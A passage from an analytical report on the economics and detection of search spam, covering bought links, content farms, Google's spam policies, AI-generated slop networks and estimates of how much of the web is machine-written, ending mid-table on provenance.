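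To test whether bought links improve search rankings, Van Goethem and colleagues set up 12 websites on expired domains, left them untouched for at least four months, and bought a package of links for each. Nine of the packages used private networks, wholly or in part, and the other three relied mainly on fake user profiles. The packages cost between $6 and $86. On Google, the four sites with the most expensive packages showed no apparent improvement, and two of them fell. On Bing, four of the 12 sites, including one with a $6 package, rose from outside the top 50 to first place.

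The researchers say that twelve sites are too few to establish how well bought links work in general. But the difference between the two search engines matters for displacement. Making a link worthless on Google doesn't put the seller out of business as long as the link still works on Bing or customers can't tell that it has stopped working.

The sellers were still in business. Starting from the networks that had sold them links, the researchers examined 52,777 sites and identified 3,552 as belonging to private networks. They estimated that one provider took in more than $100,000 a month and spent about $6,000 on servers and domains, though the $6,000 excludes staff and writing.

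Their detector relied partly on similarities between the sites, such as their layouts and page structures. The researchers reasoned that making every page look different might cost too much for the business to stay profitable. Agents weaken that assumption, but they don't help a network hide whom it links to, because it has to link to its customers. Adding a second stage that analysed the connections between sites and customers raised the share of private-network sites caught from 74% to 98%.

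Shutting down individual networks had less lasting effect. In March 2013, after the head of Google's spam team said he was looking into Russian link-selling software, Sape's users reported sharp falls in ranking. Sape dismissed the reports of a penalty as speculation. Two years later, according to Search Engine Roundtable, many users said the links still worked, and the prevailing advice was to pay a broker to pick the safer ones. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) found 32 machine-written sites linking to Sape's customers. Search Engine Roundtable also reported that Google had penalised another network, Backlinks.com, but it was still selling links when Van Goethem's team bought a package from it for $86.

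### When forgery stops paying

The history suggests an argument about any signal that raises a page's rank. Higher rank is worth money, so the signal is too. People will fake it for as long as they expect to gain more than they spend. In symbols, forgery pays while

qV > C + F

where V is what the forged signal earns if the search engine counts it, q is the chance that it does, C is the cost of making or buying it, and F is the expected loss from a penalty.

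Suppose a $30 package of links would earn a site $500 if it worked, with no penalty if it failed. If it has a one in ten chance of working, it is worth $50 on average, and people will buy it. If the search engine gets better at spotting such links and the chance falls to one in twenty, the package is worth $25 and buyers should stop. But if agents then bring the price down to $10, buying pays again, even though the filter is as good as before.

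TrustRank reduces the chance that pages spammers make themselves will improve a site's ranking, and nofollow does the same for links they post on other people's sites. Penguin at first increased the penalty for sites caught with bad links. Ignoring those links instead protects innocent sites but gives up most of the deterrent, so the chance that a bad link works has to stay low. Comment spam survives because posting it costs so little that almost any chance of success makes it worthwhile.

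Links still appear to affect rankings, which is an objection to the idea that counterfeiting makes every useful signal worthless. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found a correlation of 0.78 between the number of links to a site and its estimated search traffic, across 9,125 domains that ranked for political or conspiracy-related searches. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because popular sites attract links whether or not links made them popular. Still, Google's continuing effort to identify and cancel bought links would make little sense if links no longer affected rankings.

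The objection shows that forgery doesn't always destroy a signal, but the argument doesn't require that it always does. The argument predicts that forgery will continue wherever it pays, and that the signal will stay useful if enough of the fakes cost more than they earn. Links have remained useful because search engines stopped treating them all alike. A link from a page the spammer made now counts for little, while a link from a reputable site is expensive to buy and risky to steal. Search engines can also check links against other signals.

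Meanwhile, low-effort fake links continue to appear. *User First Intelligence* (2026) followed a new section of one website that already held 15,830 positions in search results when only 19 other domains linked to it. Within six weeks, automated networks had raised the number of linking domains to about 900, and the most common link texts were advertisements for link sellers. The section evidently didn't need these links to rank, though it may have benefited from the reputation of the rest of the site, and this was only one site.

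If search engines ranked pages higher for having a verified identity, verified identities could be bought and sold as links are. More operators would want to borrow someone else's identity documents, and the price of borrowing them would be a fair measure of how much protection the identity check gave.

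## Content farms and the rules against mass-produced pages

An operator can win search traffic without buying links by answering questions that few other pages answer. Content farms turned this into a business by choosing topics based on what people searched for and producing articles as cheaply as they could. The companies doing this around 2010 worked in different ways, but according to MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010), they shared the premise that online articles make money only on a massive scale.

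### Demand Media

Demand Media, which launched in 2006, became the standard example of a content farm. Its software compared popular search terms with the keywords advertisers were paying for, as WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina* explains. Two people then turned the chosen keywords into a headline, at 8 cents a time, and freelancers made the article or video. Computerwoche's *This blog has not been brought to you by an algorithm* put the output at 4,000 articles and videos a day. Freelancers typically earned $15 to $25 for each one, according to AdPulp's *Fortune swims, not with the main stream of letters*.

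Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* takes its title from the topic Demand considered its most valuable. Advertisers were bidding $15 to $20 a click for the phrase "donate a car", and Demand estimated that 17% of people would click on an advertisement on seeing the word "car". At those rates, each reader would bring in an average of $2.55 to $3.40 before the advertising company took its share. A $20 article would need only six to eight readers to cover its cost, or a few more once that share was deducted.

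Demand Media probably had few good topics. *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (Mitchell, 2010) gives "How to Calculate Age From Birthdate" as an example. Visitors tended to leave quickly, and the company earned about $1.60 per user when web publishers generally needed about $10 to be reliably profitable, according to Low (2011). It lost $22.4 million on revenue of $198.4 million in 2009, and another $6.3 million in the first nine months of 2010.

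By a rough estimate, if Demand kept producing 4,000 items a day for a year, it paid its freelancers between $22 million and $37 million. Using a language model to write the items almost for free would have saved the company roughly as much as it lost in 2009, or more, without any improvement in its choice of topics.

### Panda and the judgement of whole sites

On 24 February 2011 Google announced a ranking change that it later called Panda. According to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), the change lowered the ranking of sites that added little value, copied from others or were "just not very useful". Google named no targets, but the Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) linked the change to Google's months of work against content farms such as eHow, a Demand site.

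Google applied the change to whole sites, so a decent article could fall in the rankings because of the poor ones around it. This approach suits the task of catching content farms, where any single article may look passable and the problem only shows across thousands of them. Google still judges pages partly by the site they are on. In its current spam policies, it says it generally presumes that a page, including a new one, matches the quality of the rest of its domain.

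Judging whole sites also changes the economics of the kettle site. In the invented figures used earlier, each machine-written page earns 20 cents and costs 5, so 10,000 pages bring in $2,000. Suppose a Panda-style demotion would halve that, a loss of $1,000. One more weak page still adds 15 cents of profit, but it's worth publishing only if it raises the chance of demotion by less than 0.015 percentage points. The operator now has a reason to stop adding pages, but can instead spread them over many sites so that a demotion hits only one.

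Google said that Panda noticeably affected 11.8% of queries when it launched, in the United States only. In April it extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and, where it had high confidence, began using data on which sites people had blocked. Google (2011) said the new signals affected a further 2% of American queries. For most other languages the figure was typically 6–9%, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011). These percentages measure how often results changed, whether for better or worse.

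The evidence on quality is slightly better. A week before the launch, Google had released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Google didn't use that data to build the first version of Panda, but found afterwards that Panda had addressed 84% of the several dozen sites people blocked most. It called this "strong independent confirmation". The users' choices were independent of the algorithm, but Google did the comparison itself, on a small number of heavily blocked sites. The comparison doesn't show how many good sites fell in the rankings by mistake. 9to5Google's *Google explains what its Panda algorithm is looking for* reported that some smaller sites, a few of them heavy with advertising, were having trouble.

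Demand's decline is evidence from outside Google, though it has more than one possible cause. In *Epic Fail*, an account of the company's rise and fall, a former executive recalls that Panda terrified the investors. Saul Hansell, who had run a rival content farm at AOL, blamed the articles, saying that millions of people had gone to eHow and realised it didn't answer their questions. After a later Google change hit the company again, Demand was still the 25th most popular site in the United States, but it was losing visitors fast. Panda probably did serious damage, but the full effect took years, and readers may have been leaving anyway.

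### Why Google stopped asking who wrote the page

Google also had a rule against "automatically generated content", written when such text was usually easy to recognise. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*, traces how it changed. In April 2022 Google narrowed the rule to material intended to manipulate rankings, although one of its search specialists was still telling site owners that machine-written text broke the guidelines. ChatGPT came out that November. By February 2023 Google's position was that appropriate use of AI was fine but automation mainly meant to manipulate rankings was spam.

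A case from late 2023 shows what the rule had to deal with. The marketer Jake Ward described copying the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and using AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. Ward claimed 3.6 million visits and called it an "SEO heist" (SEO stands for search engine optimisation). Between early October and mid-December, Causal's traffic fell by more than two-thirds, from roughly 610,000 visits to 190,000. Google may well have caused the fall, but the traffic figures alone can't establish that.

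In March 2024 Google replaced the old rule with one against scaled content abuse, which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. The rule applies "no matter how it's created". Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that it isn't always clear whether low-quality pages came purely from automation. Someone can lightly edit machine-written text, or pay people to write text just as empty. A ban on machine-written pages would have required Google to prove how a page was written, which it often couldn't see, and would still have allowed the pages written by Demand's freelancers.

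Google changed its ranking systems at the same time. Its helpful content system, launched in August 2022, had produced a single signal about whether a site's pages served readers or search engines. In March 2024 Google began using several signals and systems instead. Elizabeth Tucker, a Google director, projected that the changes together would cut what Google considers low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%.

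Google enforces the rule through SpamBrain, which demotes sites without notice, and through human reviewers, whose penalties come with a notice and a right of appeal. Rijo points out that Google's rules for publishers also bar its advertisements from pages that break the spam policies, so a site can lose its visitors and its Google advertising income together.

### A million accurate pages

Suppose an agent uses an accurate database of water hardness to publish a page for each of a million addresses, giving the local figure and how often to descale a kettle there. Every page is correct and was written by a program, but neither fact is enough to decide whether the pages break Google's rule.

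If the operator measured the water, and hardness really varies from street to street, each page gives information that no other page does. That looks acceptable, however many pages there are. If the operator copied the figures from a water company's public table and added nothing, the pages fall under Google's rule against scraping. It is harder to judge a site whose measurements are original but whose database holds only 2,000 distinct readings. Its million pages repeat each reading 500 times on average. A single page with a search box would serve readers just as well, and the extra pages mostly give the operator more chances to match a query. If the pages also steer everyone to one shop selling descaler, they resemble what Google calls doorway abuse.

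Google can see why a page was made no more easily than it can see who wrote it. It has to infer the purpose from repetition, copying and lack of value, but an honest owner may have built a page for each address because the software made that easy. Wanting search traffic doesn't identify a spammer either, since nearly everyone who publishes a reference page hopes that search engines will send readers to it. Google has never published a page count or publishing rate that triggers the rule. A published number would help honest owners, but spammers would stay just below it.

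The pages could also lose their search rankings without breaking any rule. Google regularly makes core updates, which are broad changes to ranking that aren't aimed at rule-breakers. *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) compares the November 2026 core update to Panda and advises site owners to check which folders of templated pages lost visibility. *Twas The Core Before Core* (Gabe, 2026) reports that the update began on 10 November and that most of the affected sites moved in the rankings on the 13th and 14th. Gabe found the independent tools that estimate search visibility so inconsistent that he relied on Google's own reports to site owners, which makes it hard for outsiders to measure an update's effects.

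Google has also been updating its spam filters often, which Gabe attributes to people gaming AI search. On 15 May 2026, it clarified that its spam policies cover AI-generated answers in its search engine, after a BBC reporter had shown how easily a false claim could get into them. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that this applied existing rules and added none. The year's third spam update, on 18 August, also added no new categories of spam. *Google Rolls Out September 2026 Spam Update Globally* (Southern, 2026) reports that another update began on 24 September, in all languages. It took two weeks, while the previous few had taken two days, according to *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026). These dates don't show how much spam Google removed.

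### Renting a good name

Once a search engine trusts a site by name, other publishers have a reason to rent space on it, a practice that people in the search trade call parasite SEO. A casino review on a new domain starts with no reputation, but in a folder on a respected medical site it benefits from Google's presumption that new pages match the rest of the domain. Suppose moving the review there raises its visits from 40 to 400. At half a cent per visit, its income rises from $0.20 to $2.00, which gives the writer and the site's owner an extra $1.80 to divide.

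Of the ways around site-level judgement, publishing on a reputable site that someone else owns matters most for identity checks. A check would confirm that a real newspaper or university owns the site, but the problem is what the owner has let someone else publish there.

Google's March 2024 rules called this site reputation abuse. They covered outside companies' pages that a site published with little or no oversight to exploit its standing in search. Advertising features meant for a publication's regular readers were still allowed. Google tightened the rule that November. It explained in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that moving the pages to another established site might just move the problem there, while moving them to a new domain with no reputation was far less likely to cause one. Google was objecting to the borrowed standing, so this difference applied even if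 the casino review was identical in both places.

Publishers said the rule cost them revenue, and RTÉ reported in November 2025 that the European Commission had opened an investigation. Google gave way, and since 30 August 2026 its penalties under this rule haven't applied to results shown in the European Economic Area (the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the rented section as separate from its host, so that it ranks on its own merits over time. The Commission welcomed what it called the "repeal" of a policy that had unfairly penalised publishers, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Google still objects that an overbroad use of EU competition law could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results.

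Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, describes the European remedy as "a withdrawal of a subsidy". The remedy resembles Google's earlier decision to ignore bad links instead of punishing the sites that had them. Separation seems a good fit for rented reputation, because it takes away the one thing the tenant was paying for. But Google gives no timetable for separation, and a tenant can make money until it happens. The host risks little inside or outside Europe, since even the penalty used outside Europe normally falls only on the rented pages. A host that loses one tenant can look for another, unless Google decides that the host is deliberately evading the rules.

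Google's reviewers now look at how much control the host really has over a section. They consider whether the section looks like the rest of the site, whether its quality is similar, whether somebody takes responsibility for it and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. Google says that, outside Europe, it would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oils that was copied from a marketplace and placed on a business publication's site with no menu leading to it. It says it probably wouldn't act against a coupon section for which the publisher openly takes editorial responsibility.

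This is about as close as Google's spam rules come to addressing who is responsible for a page. Naming an editor as responsible for a coupon section means much more at a well-known newspaper, which has something to lose if the section is bad, than on an unknown site, whose owner can invent an editor for nothing.

### AutoBait

Google also has rules against expired domain abuse, which is buying a lapsed domain and filling it with worthless pages in the hope that the domain's old reputation will help them rank. Google's examples include casino content on a domain that once belonged to an elementary school.

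The operators of AutoBait used lapsed domains on a large scale. DoubleVerify, a company that checks where advertisements appear, exposed the network in March 2026. Its report *Inside an AI Slop Factory* describes more than 200 domains that each looked like an independent lifestyle blog. They carried the same AI-generated articles and images, and had shown tens of millions of advertisements. Many of the domains had once held legitimate sites, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation*. One was tied to a financial blogger who had died.

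The operators mistakenly left the instructions for their language model in code that every visitor's browser downloads, which let outsiders see how the network worked. The model was to open each slideshow with "the most sensational or shocking points" and to put fear, anger, shock or relief into every paragraph. Photographs were supposed to look as if a real person had casually taken them on a smartphone. PPC Land's *DoubleVerify exposes AutoBait, an AI slop network costing advertisers millions* identifies the image generator as a top-tier commercial model.

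Each article page cost less than $2.25. That is far more than the five cents in the kettle example, but at most about a seventh of what Demand paid its freelancers. The exposed instructions look more like part of a scripted pipeline than the work of an agent publisher, because people had fixed the formula in advance. As with link farms, an agent could hide the repetition by varying the formula from site to site.

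Demoting sites like these in Google's results would do little to stop them if they can get visitors elsewhere. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes other sites made to show ads, which attract visitors by running ads of their own. One site drew more than 800,000 visits in a single January. DoubleVerify has seen the number of sites using this method grow from a dozen to hundreds since 2024. It is unknown whether search penalties pushed any of their operators to buy visitors.

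### From pages to operators

A reviewer who saw only one AutoBait site might have taken it for a poor blog. The evidence of abuse came from comparing the sites. Google's policies already list creating several sites to hide the scale of an operation as a form of scaled content abuse, and they allow Google to take broader action against people who open new sites to keep breaking the rules. To apply these policies, Google has to work out which sites belong to the same operation.

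Google researchers Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) describe a system that evaluates video channels in groups in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*. They explain that checking videos one by one fails when AI can make every copy slightly different. Their system groups accounts that appear related into clusters, then checks whether each cluster contains a lot of synthetic spam, with help from language models adapted to recognise new kinds. If it does, the platform terminates the whole cluster. Over six months, the platform removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters.

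The paper identifies the platform only as a major video service, but Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* concludes that YouTube appears to be using the system. In another version of the abstract, Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) call the system a framework "designed for" such platforms, but the count of terminated channels makes sense only if somebody ran it.

The clusters were small, averaging 2.6 channels each. Perhaps most operators were small too, or perhaps the larger ones hid their connections well enough that the system found only fragments of their networks. The researchers also say that automation saved about 83 hours of human review, cutting reviews by half. If that covers the same six months and "half" refers to hours, people would have spent about 166 hours on this work without the automation, or 12 seconds for each terminated cluster. So people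 probably never looked at most of the clusters, which makes the rate of mistakes important, but the number of terminations doesn't show that rate. Someone who shared equipment with a spammer could lose a channel without having posted any spam.

*The Synthetic Gap*, by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, describes SAFE, a second Google design, which automates the investigation of suspicious clusters of channels. One AI agent examines the connections between channels, another looks at how they behave, and a third studies their videos. A fourth weighs these findings and gives a verdict. The behaviour agent might report that every channel in a cluster runs the same version of an operating system and uploads within the same five seconds.

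The paper mentions early results in which SAFE shortened investigations, but it gives no figures for speed or accuracy. It lists measures that the team "will use", including how often SAFE agrees with a human analyst. Agreement is a reasonable first measure, but it would count shared errors as successes, such as when SAFE and the analyst both mistake a busy family business for a spam network.

Both systems depend on information that a video platform has and a search engine mostly lacks. The platform runs the accounts, so it can see the device, network and exact time of each upload. A search engine sees finished pages on other companies' computers. It can compare their layouts, links and hosting, but thousands of unrelated sites share the same blogging software and large hosts. An agency that builds sites for 200 dentists could look a lot like AutoBait.

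The penalty is also weaker on the web. A video platform can delete a channel, but Google can only remove a site from its own results. The site stays online, and people can still reach it through other search engines or advertisements.

The web's closest equivalent to a platform's account records is split among registrars, hosts and advertising companies. The advertising companies may hold the most useful part, because a network like AutoBait has to collect its earnings somewhere. If the earnings from 200 seemingly unrelated blogs go to one account, the company paying them can see that the blogs are connected. Operators could spread the income over many people's accounts, but they would have to find those people, pay them and trust them with the money.

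## How much of the web is machine-written, and how that is measured

Google's rule against scaled content abuse applies whether a person or a program wrote a page, but most statistics about AI on the web measure only whether a program wrote it. The published figures run from 10% to 74%. They are not estimates of how much of the web is spam, because "machine-written", "mass-produced" and "worthless" mean different things.

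Machine writing, mass production and poor quality can each occur without the other two. A plumber who uses a chatbot to write ten accurate pages about the firm's services has a small, useful, machine-written site. A publisher that pays hundreds of people to write sound how-to guides is mass-producing pages without a machine. One person can write a single page of made-up medical advice by hand. Demand Media's weaker articles were mass-produced and close to worthless, but people wrote them all.

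*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether machine-written pages are less accurate. The study sampled newly archived English pages each month from August 2022 to May 2025. A language model picked out factual claims, and 50 paid people checked them. Months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher share of false claims. But each person checked only five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month, and could easily have missed a real effect. The study did find that machine-written pages were more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages were.

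### Judging a site by 15 of its pages

*DeGenTWeb*, by a team led from the University of Southern California, explains its method more openly than most other counts. It looks for machine-dominant sites, meaning those whose informational prose is mostly written by language models. Sites where people write the text and a model polishes it don't qualify.

Web text rarely carries a watermark or signature, so the researchers had to judge from the wording whether a machine wrote it. They used Binoculars, a free detector whose low scores suggest machine writing. It relies on the fact that language models tend to produce words that other language models can predict. Binoculars measures how predictable a passage is to one model, then adjusts the result using a second, closely related model, because some kinds of text are predictable whoever writes them.

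The detector's scores for human and machine pages overlap, so with a single cut-off it recognised only 87% of the pages on machine-dominant sites. It also does badly on short passages and on anything that isn't continuous prose, such as a list of links. Before running the detector, the researchers therefore kept only English pages with at least 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. They then removed pages that didn't read like prose or that shared more than half their text with other pages on the same site. About a fifth of the 50 million pages they took from Common Crawl remained.

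The system scores 15 of the surviving pages from each site and summarises the scores in nine numbers: the score that 10% of the pages fall below, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. A simple classifier, trained on sites of known authorship, uses those numbers to classify the site. It missed 15.2% of machine-dominant sites when using one page per site, and 1.5% when using 15.

The team used 10,000 sites archived in 2014, before language models were in wide use, as human-written examples. It made machine-dominant examples by replacing the main text of 1,172 sites with text from eight language models. In nine out of ten trials, the system wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the human-written sites, which is six in a test set of 5,000. One of its errors was to flag a site that hosts the Bible, probably because the text is so common in training data that it is highly predictable to a language model.

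### When one flagged site in six is innocent

An error rate as low as 0.12% matters when most sites are human-written, because a looser detector produces many false accusations. Suppose 5% of 10,000 sites are machine-dominant, and a detector catches all 500 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 9,500, it wrongly flags 95 sites, about one in six of the 595 it flags in total.

In general, if p is the share of sites that are machine-dominant, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate, then

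innocent share of flagged sites = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + ps)

With the same 5% prevalence and a false positive rate of 0.12%, the detector flags about 11 human-written sites along with the 500 machine-written ones, so roughly one in 45 flagged sites is a false positive.

A false positive rate of 1% is realistic. An earlier version of the system, described in *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.22% of the sites whose pages all predated ChatGPT.

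The formula also shows that as a detector goes out of date, a larger share of its flags are wrong, even if it flags human-written sites at the same rate. Suppose machine-dominant sites move to newer models and the detector now catches only 20% of them, while still flagging 1% of human-written sites. It then flags 100 machine-dominant sites and 95 human-written ones, so almost half of its flags are wrong.

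Researchers can correct for such errors when they estimate a total, but that doesn't help an individual writer whom a detector has flagged. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI, and the paper reports no conclusive finding.

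### Machine-dominant sites in the archive and in Bing

DeGenTWeb classified 117,069 Common Crawl sites, covering 2020 to July 2026, and found that 7.3% were machine-dominant. The share was much higher among newer sites, with each site dated by its earliest archived page in the sample. It rose from 2.0% of sites from late 2022 to 25.0% of those from early 2025, and was 20.9% for those from January to July 2026.

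These figures apply only to sites with at least 15 pages of English prose, which would exclude the plumber's ten-page site. The team began with about 1.3 million sites and could classify 9% of them.

Some older sites have also switched to machine writing. For 34,172 sites, the researchers compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's launch. The later pages scored as clearly more machine-like on 14% of the sites. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of the sites showed such a shift.

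To see what searchers come across, the team entered 10,000 titles from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, into Bing between February and August 2025. Of the 18,169 sites it could classify in the results, 13.6% were machine-dominant. At least one machine-dominant site appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of the searches. Among sites that reached the top 20, Bing barely penalised the machine-dominant ones, whose median rank was 12, against 11 for the rest. Bing may have kept other machine-dominant sites out of the top 20 altogether.

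About two-thirds of the machine-dominant sites in Bing's results had existed before 2023. A third of these older sites had been dormant or nearly empty, which fits the trade in expired domains. Many of the others had switched to machine writing, and they seem to have published faster once they did. Among sites with a steady earlier record, the typical machine-dominant site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's launch as before it, compared with 0.7 times for the typical comparison site.

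Evidence on how often AI-written pages appear in Google's results is mixed. Ahrefs' *AI-Generated Content Does Not Hurt Your Google Rankings (600,000 Pages Analyzed)* reports that 4.6% of the pages in the top 20 results were purely AI-written and 81.9% mixed AI and human writing. But Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* cites a separate Graphite study in which articles written mostly by AI largely did not appear in Google. Both companies work in search marketing.

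### Money and shared owners

DeGenTWeb found a clear financial incentive on 79.6% of the machine-dominant sites in the Common Crawl sample, against 59.9% of other sites. That doesn't make the machine-dominant sites spam, since many belonged to ordinary businesses such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics.

Only 3.1% of these sites had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and they were more likely to use AdSense. The researchers conclude that these sites, like the kettle site, tend to make their money from one-off visits and make less effort to bring readers back.

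An AdSense site shows its account number in the page's code, so outsiders can tell when several sites use the same account. Among sites with such a number, 17.3% of machine-dominant sites shared it with another site in the sample, compared with 8.8% of the rest. Matching account numbers is a cruder version of the clustering that Google uses on video channels.

The largest group was 18 sites with more than 290,000 posts in total, and their advertising revenue all went to one account. Each site covered one narrow keyword, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. It seems unlikely that anyone checked all the posts, since an editor spending five minutes on each would need about 12 years of full-time work.

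If the account's owner went through the usual AdSense check, Google already knew who was collecting the money. The 18 sites still carried advertising when the researchers found them, although the paper doesn't establish that the sites broke Google's rules.

### Newer models and the dip after early 2025

The team treats its figures as lower bounds because Binoculars misses text from many recent models. In April 2025 the system recognised nearly all the sites the researchers made with Wix, a commercial website builder. After Wix overhauled its AI builder in September 2026, the system recognised none of 67 new sites.

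The researchers also made seven test sites with each of nine models released in 2026. The system detected none of the sites written by GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. It did better with some of the other models, including DeepSeek V3.2.

Pangram, a commercial detector, did much better, correctly classifying all 1,320 pages in a trial, half from the new Wix sites and half from 2014. The trial cost about $100, and checking 100,000 sites this way would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 using Binoculars. In Graphite's larger test, however, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.84% of articles published before ChatGPT. At that rate, it would have misclassified about 12 of the 660 pages from 2014, so its accuracy probably depends on the kind of page and on where the tester sets the cut-off.

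This makes it hard to interpret the fall in the share of new sites that were machine-dominant, from 25.0% in early 2025 to 20.9% in 2026. The researchers suspect that publishers moved to newer models whose text Binoculars can't recognise, but it may be that fewer new sites really were machine-dominant. The 2026 group is also small, at 2,839 sites, though the sampling error for a random sample of that size would normally be only about 1.5 percentage points either way.

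Other data support that explanation. Visokay and colleagues combined Binoculars with an open version of Pangram and corrected for both detectors' errors. They estimated that the share of all pages containing AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors and found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025.

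The machine-written share of the whole web can rise even while the share of new articles stays flat. If a web of 1,000 pages has 150 machine-written ones and gains 200 new pages, half of them machine-written, the total share rises from 15% to about 21%. Neither study shows a decline, so the dip probably comes more from the detector than from a change in the web.

### Why the estimates run from 10% to 74%

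The main estimates of how much of the web is machine-written differ in both what they sample and what they count. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) gives the highest of the well-known figures, from an Ahrefs study of pages created in April 2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, gives one of the lowest.

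| Source | Sample | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| *DeGenTWeb* | Sites with enough English prose, first archived January–July 2026 | Prose mostly machine-written | 20.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, August 2026 | Any AI writing or editing | 24% |
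| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English sites, mid-2025 | AI-written or AI-assisted | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI-written | 50% |
| Law | New pages, April 2025 | Any AI text | 74% |

All of these estimates are well below the 90% that a 2022 Europol report predicted for 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

The age of the pages explains much of the difference between estimates. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 10% of all pages but in 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's launch. The 35% matches the figure from Dolezal and colleagues, but it is less reliable than it seems. According to Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages aren't a random selection.

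The definition of machine-written matters even more. Gandon (2026) quotes the breakdown behind the Ahrefs figure: 2.5% of the new pages were purely AI-written and 71.7% were a mixture, so the same study can support a headline of 74% or 2.5%. The detectors Graphite used rarely reported mixtures. GPTZero gave that label to 6.4% of articles, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. The samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. It seems likely that the companies' detectors use different definitions of a mixture.

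The disagreement between Pew and Visokay's team is more puzzling, because both used Common Crawl and the open version of Pangram, a month apart. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-language pages are machine-written, more than three times Pew's figure. Part of the difference arises because Visokay's team excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of the archive. Counting all the excluded pages as human-written would lower the estimate to about 19%. Pew also ran the detector on the full text of each page, which can include menus and footers, and did not adjust for machine-written pages that the detector missed. It is unclear how much each of these choices contributes to the difference.

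Visokay and colleagues provide the best evidence on where machine-written text appears. They estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contain some, compared with about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The share is 11.6% on the few hundred domains with the highest PageRank and 27.5% on the least-linked 90% of domains. The least-linked 99% account for 79% of the growth since 2021, somewhat more than their 70.5% share of pages.

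### Lists of AI news sites

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, lists machine-written sites instead of estimating their share of the web. The list began in May 2023 with 49 sites in seven languages. iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* describes them as the old content-farm business with AI in place of the human authors. By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) had identified 3,006 sites and was finding 300 to 500 more a month. The public tracker, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues' *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, gives the same total in its 17 March update.

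NewsGuard's list of AI-generated news sites has become about 60 times longer, but the number of such sites may not have grown as much, because NewsGuard has changed how it finds them. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* explains that in 2023 the analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce. That would mostly have caught careless publishers. NewsGuard now uses Pangram, an AI-text detector, to find candidate sites, which its analysts then review.

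The change of method may also affect the monthly rate. NewsGuard says its total had "more than doubled" in a year, which could mean an average of as few as 125 additions a month. The recent rate of 300 to 500 a month could reflect faster growth, or a better detector finding sites that already existed.

NewsGuard's definition is also much narrower than the others. A site must look like the work of human journalists, fail to disclose its use of AI and publish without significant human oversight. The plumber's site would not count, since nobody would take it for a news outlet. Even so, the list is far from complete. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports more than 15,000 in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages.

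### The missing count of agents

None of these studies measures how many sites agents run. Detectors analyze the finished text, which doesn't show who chose the topic or whether anyone approved the page. A person using a chatbot, a scripted pipeline and an agent publisher could all post the same article. NewsGuard's test for human oversight comes closest to identifying agent-run sites, but it wouldn't distinguish an agent from a scripted pipeline that nobody supervises.

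The site counts would also miss much of what agents are known to have done. OpenAI's agents posted on other people's wikis, and TomWikiAssist wrote articles for Wikipedia, so neither activity created a new machine-dominant site. Counting agents would require records held by hosts, platforms and model providers, such as which accounts publish through automated tools and whether a person approves each post.

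## Provenance: what can be shown about where a page came from

Provenance is information that others can check about who or what made an item and how anyone has changed it since. Somebody has to attach or record this information, so it depends on publishers being willing to do so or to use tools that do. A detector, by contrast, uses only the wording of a page to estimate whether a machine wrote it.

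A green tick on the kettle page could stand for any of four claims, and proving one doesn't prove the others.

| Claim | What could support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
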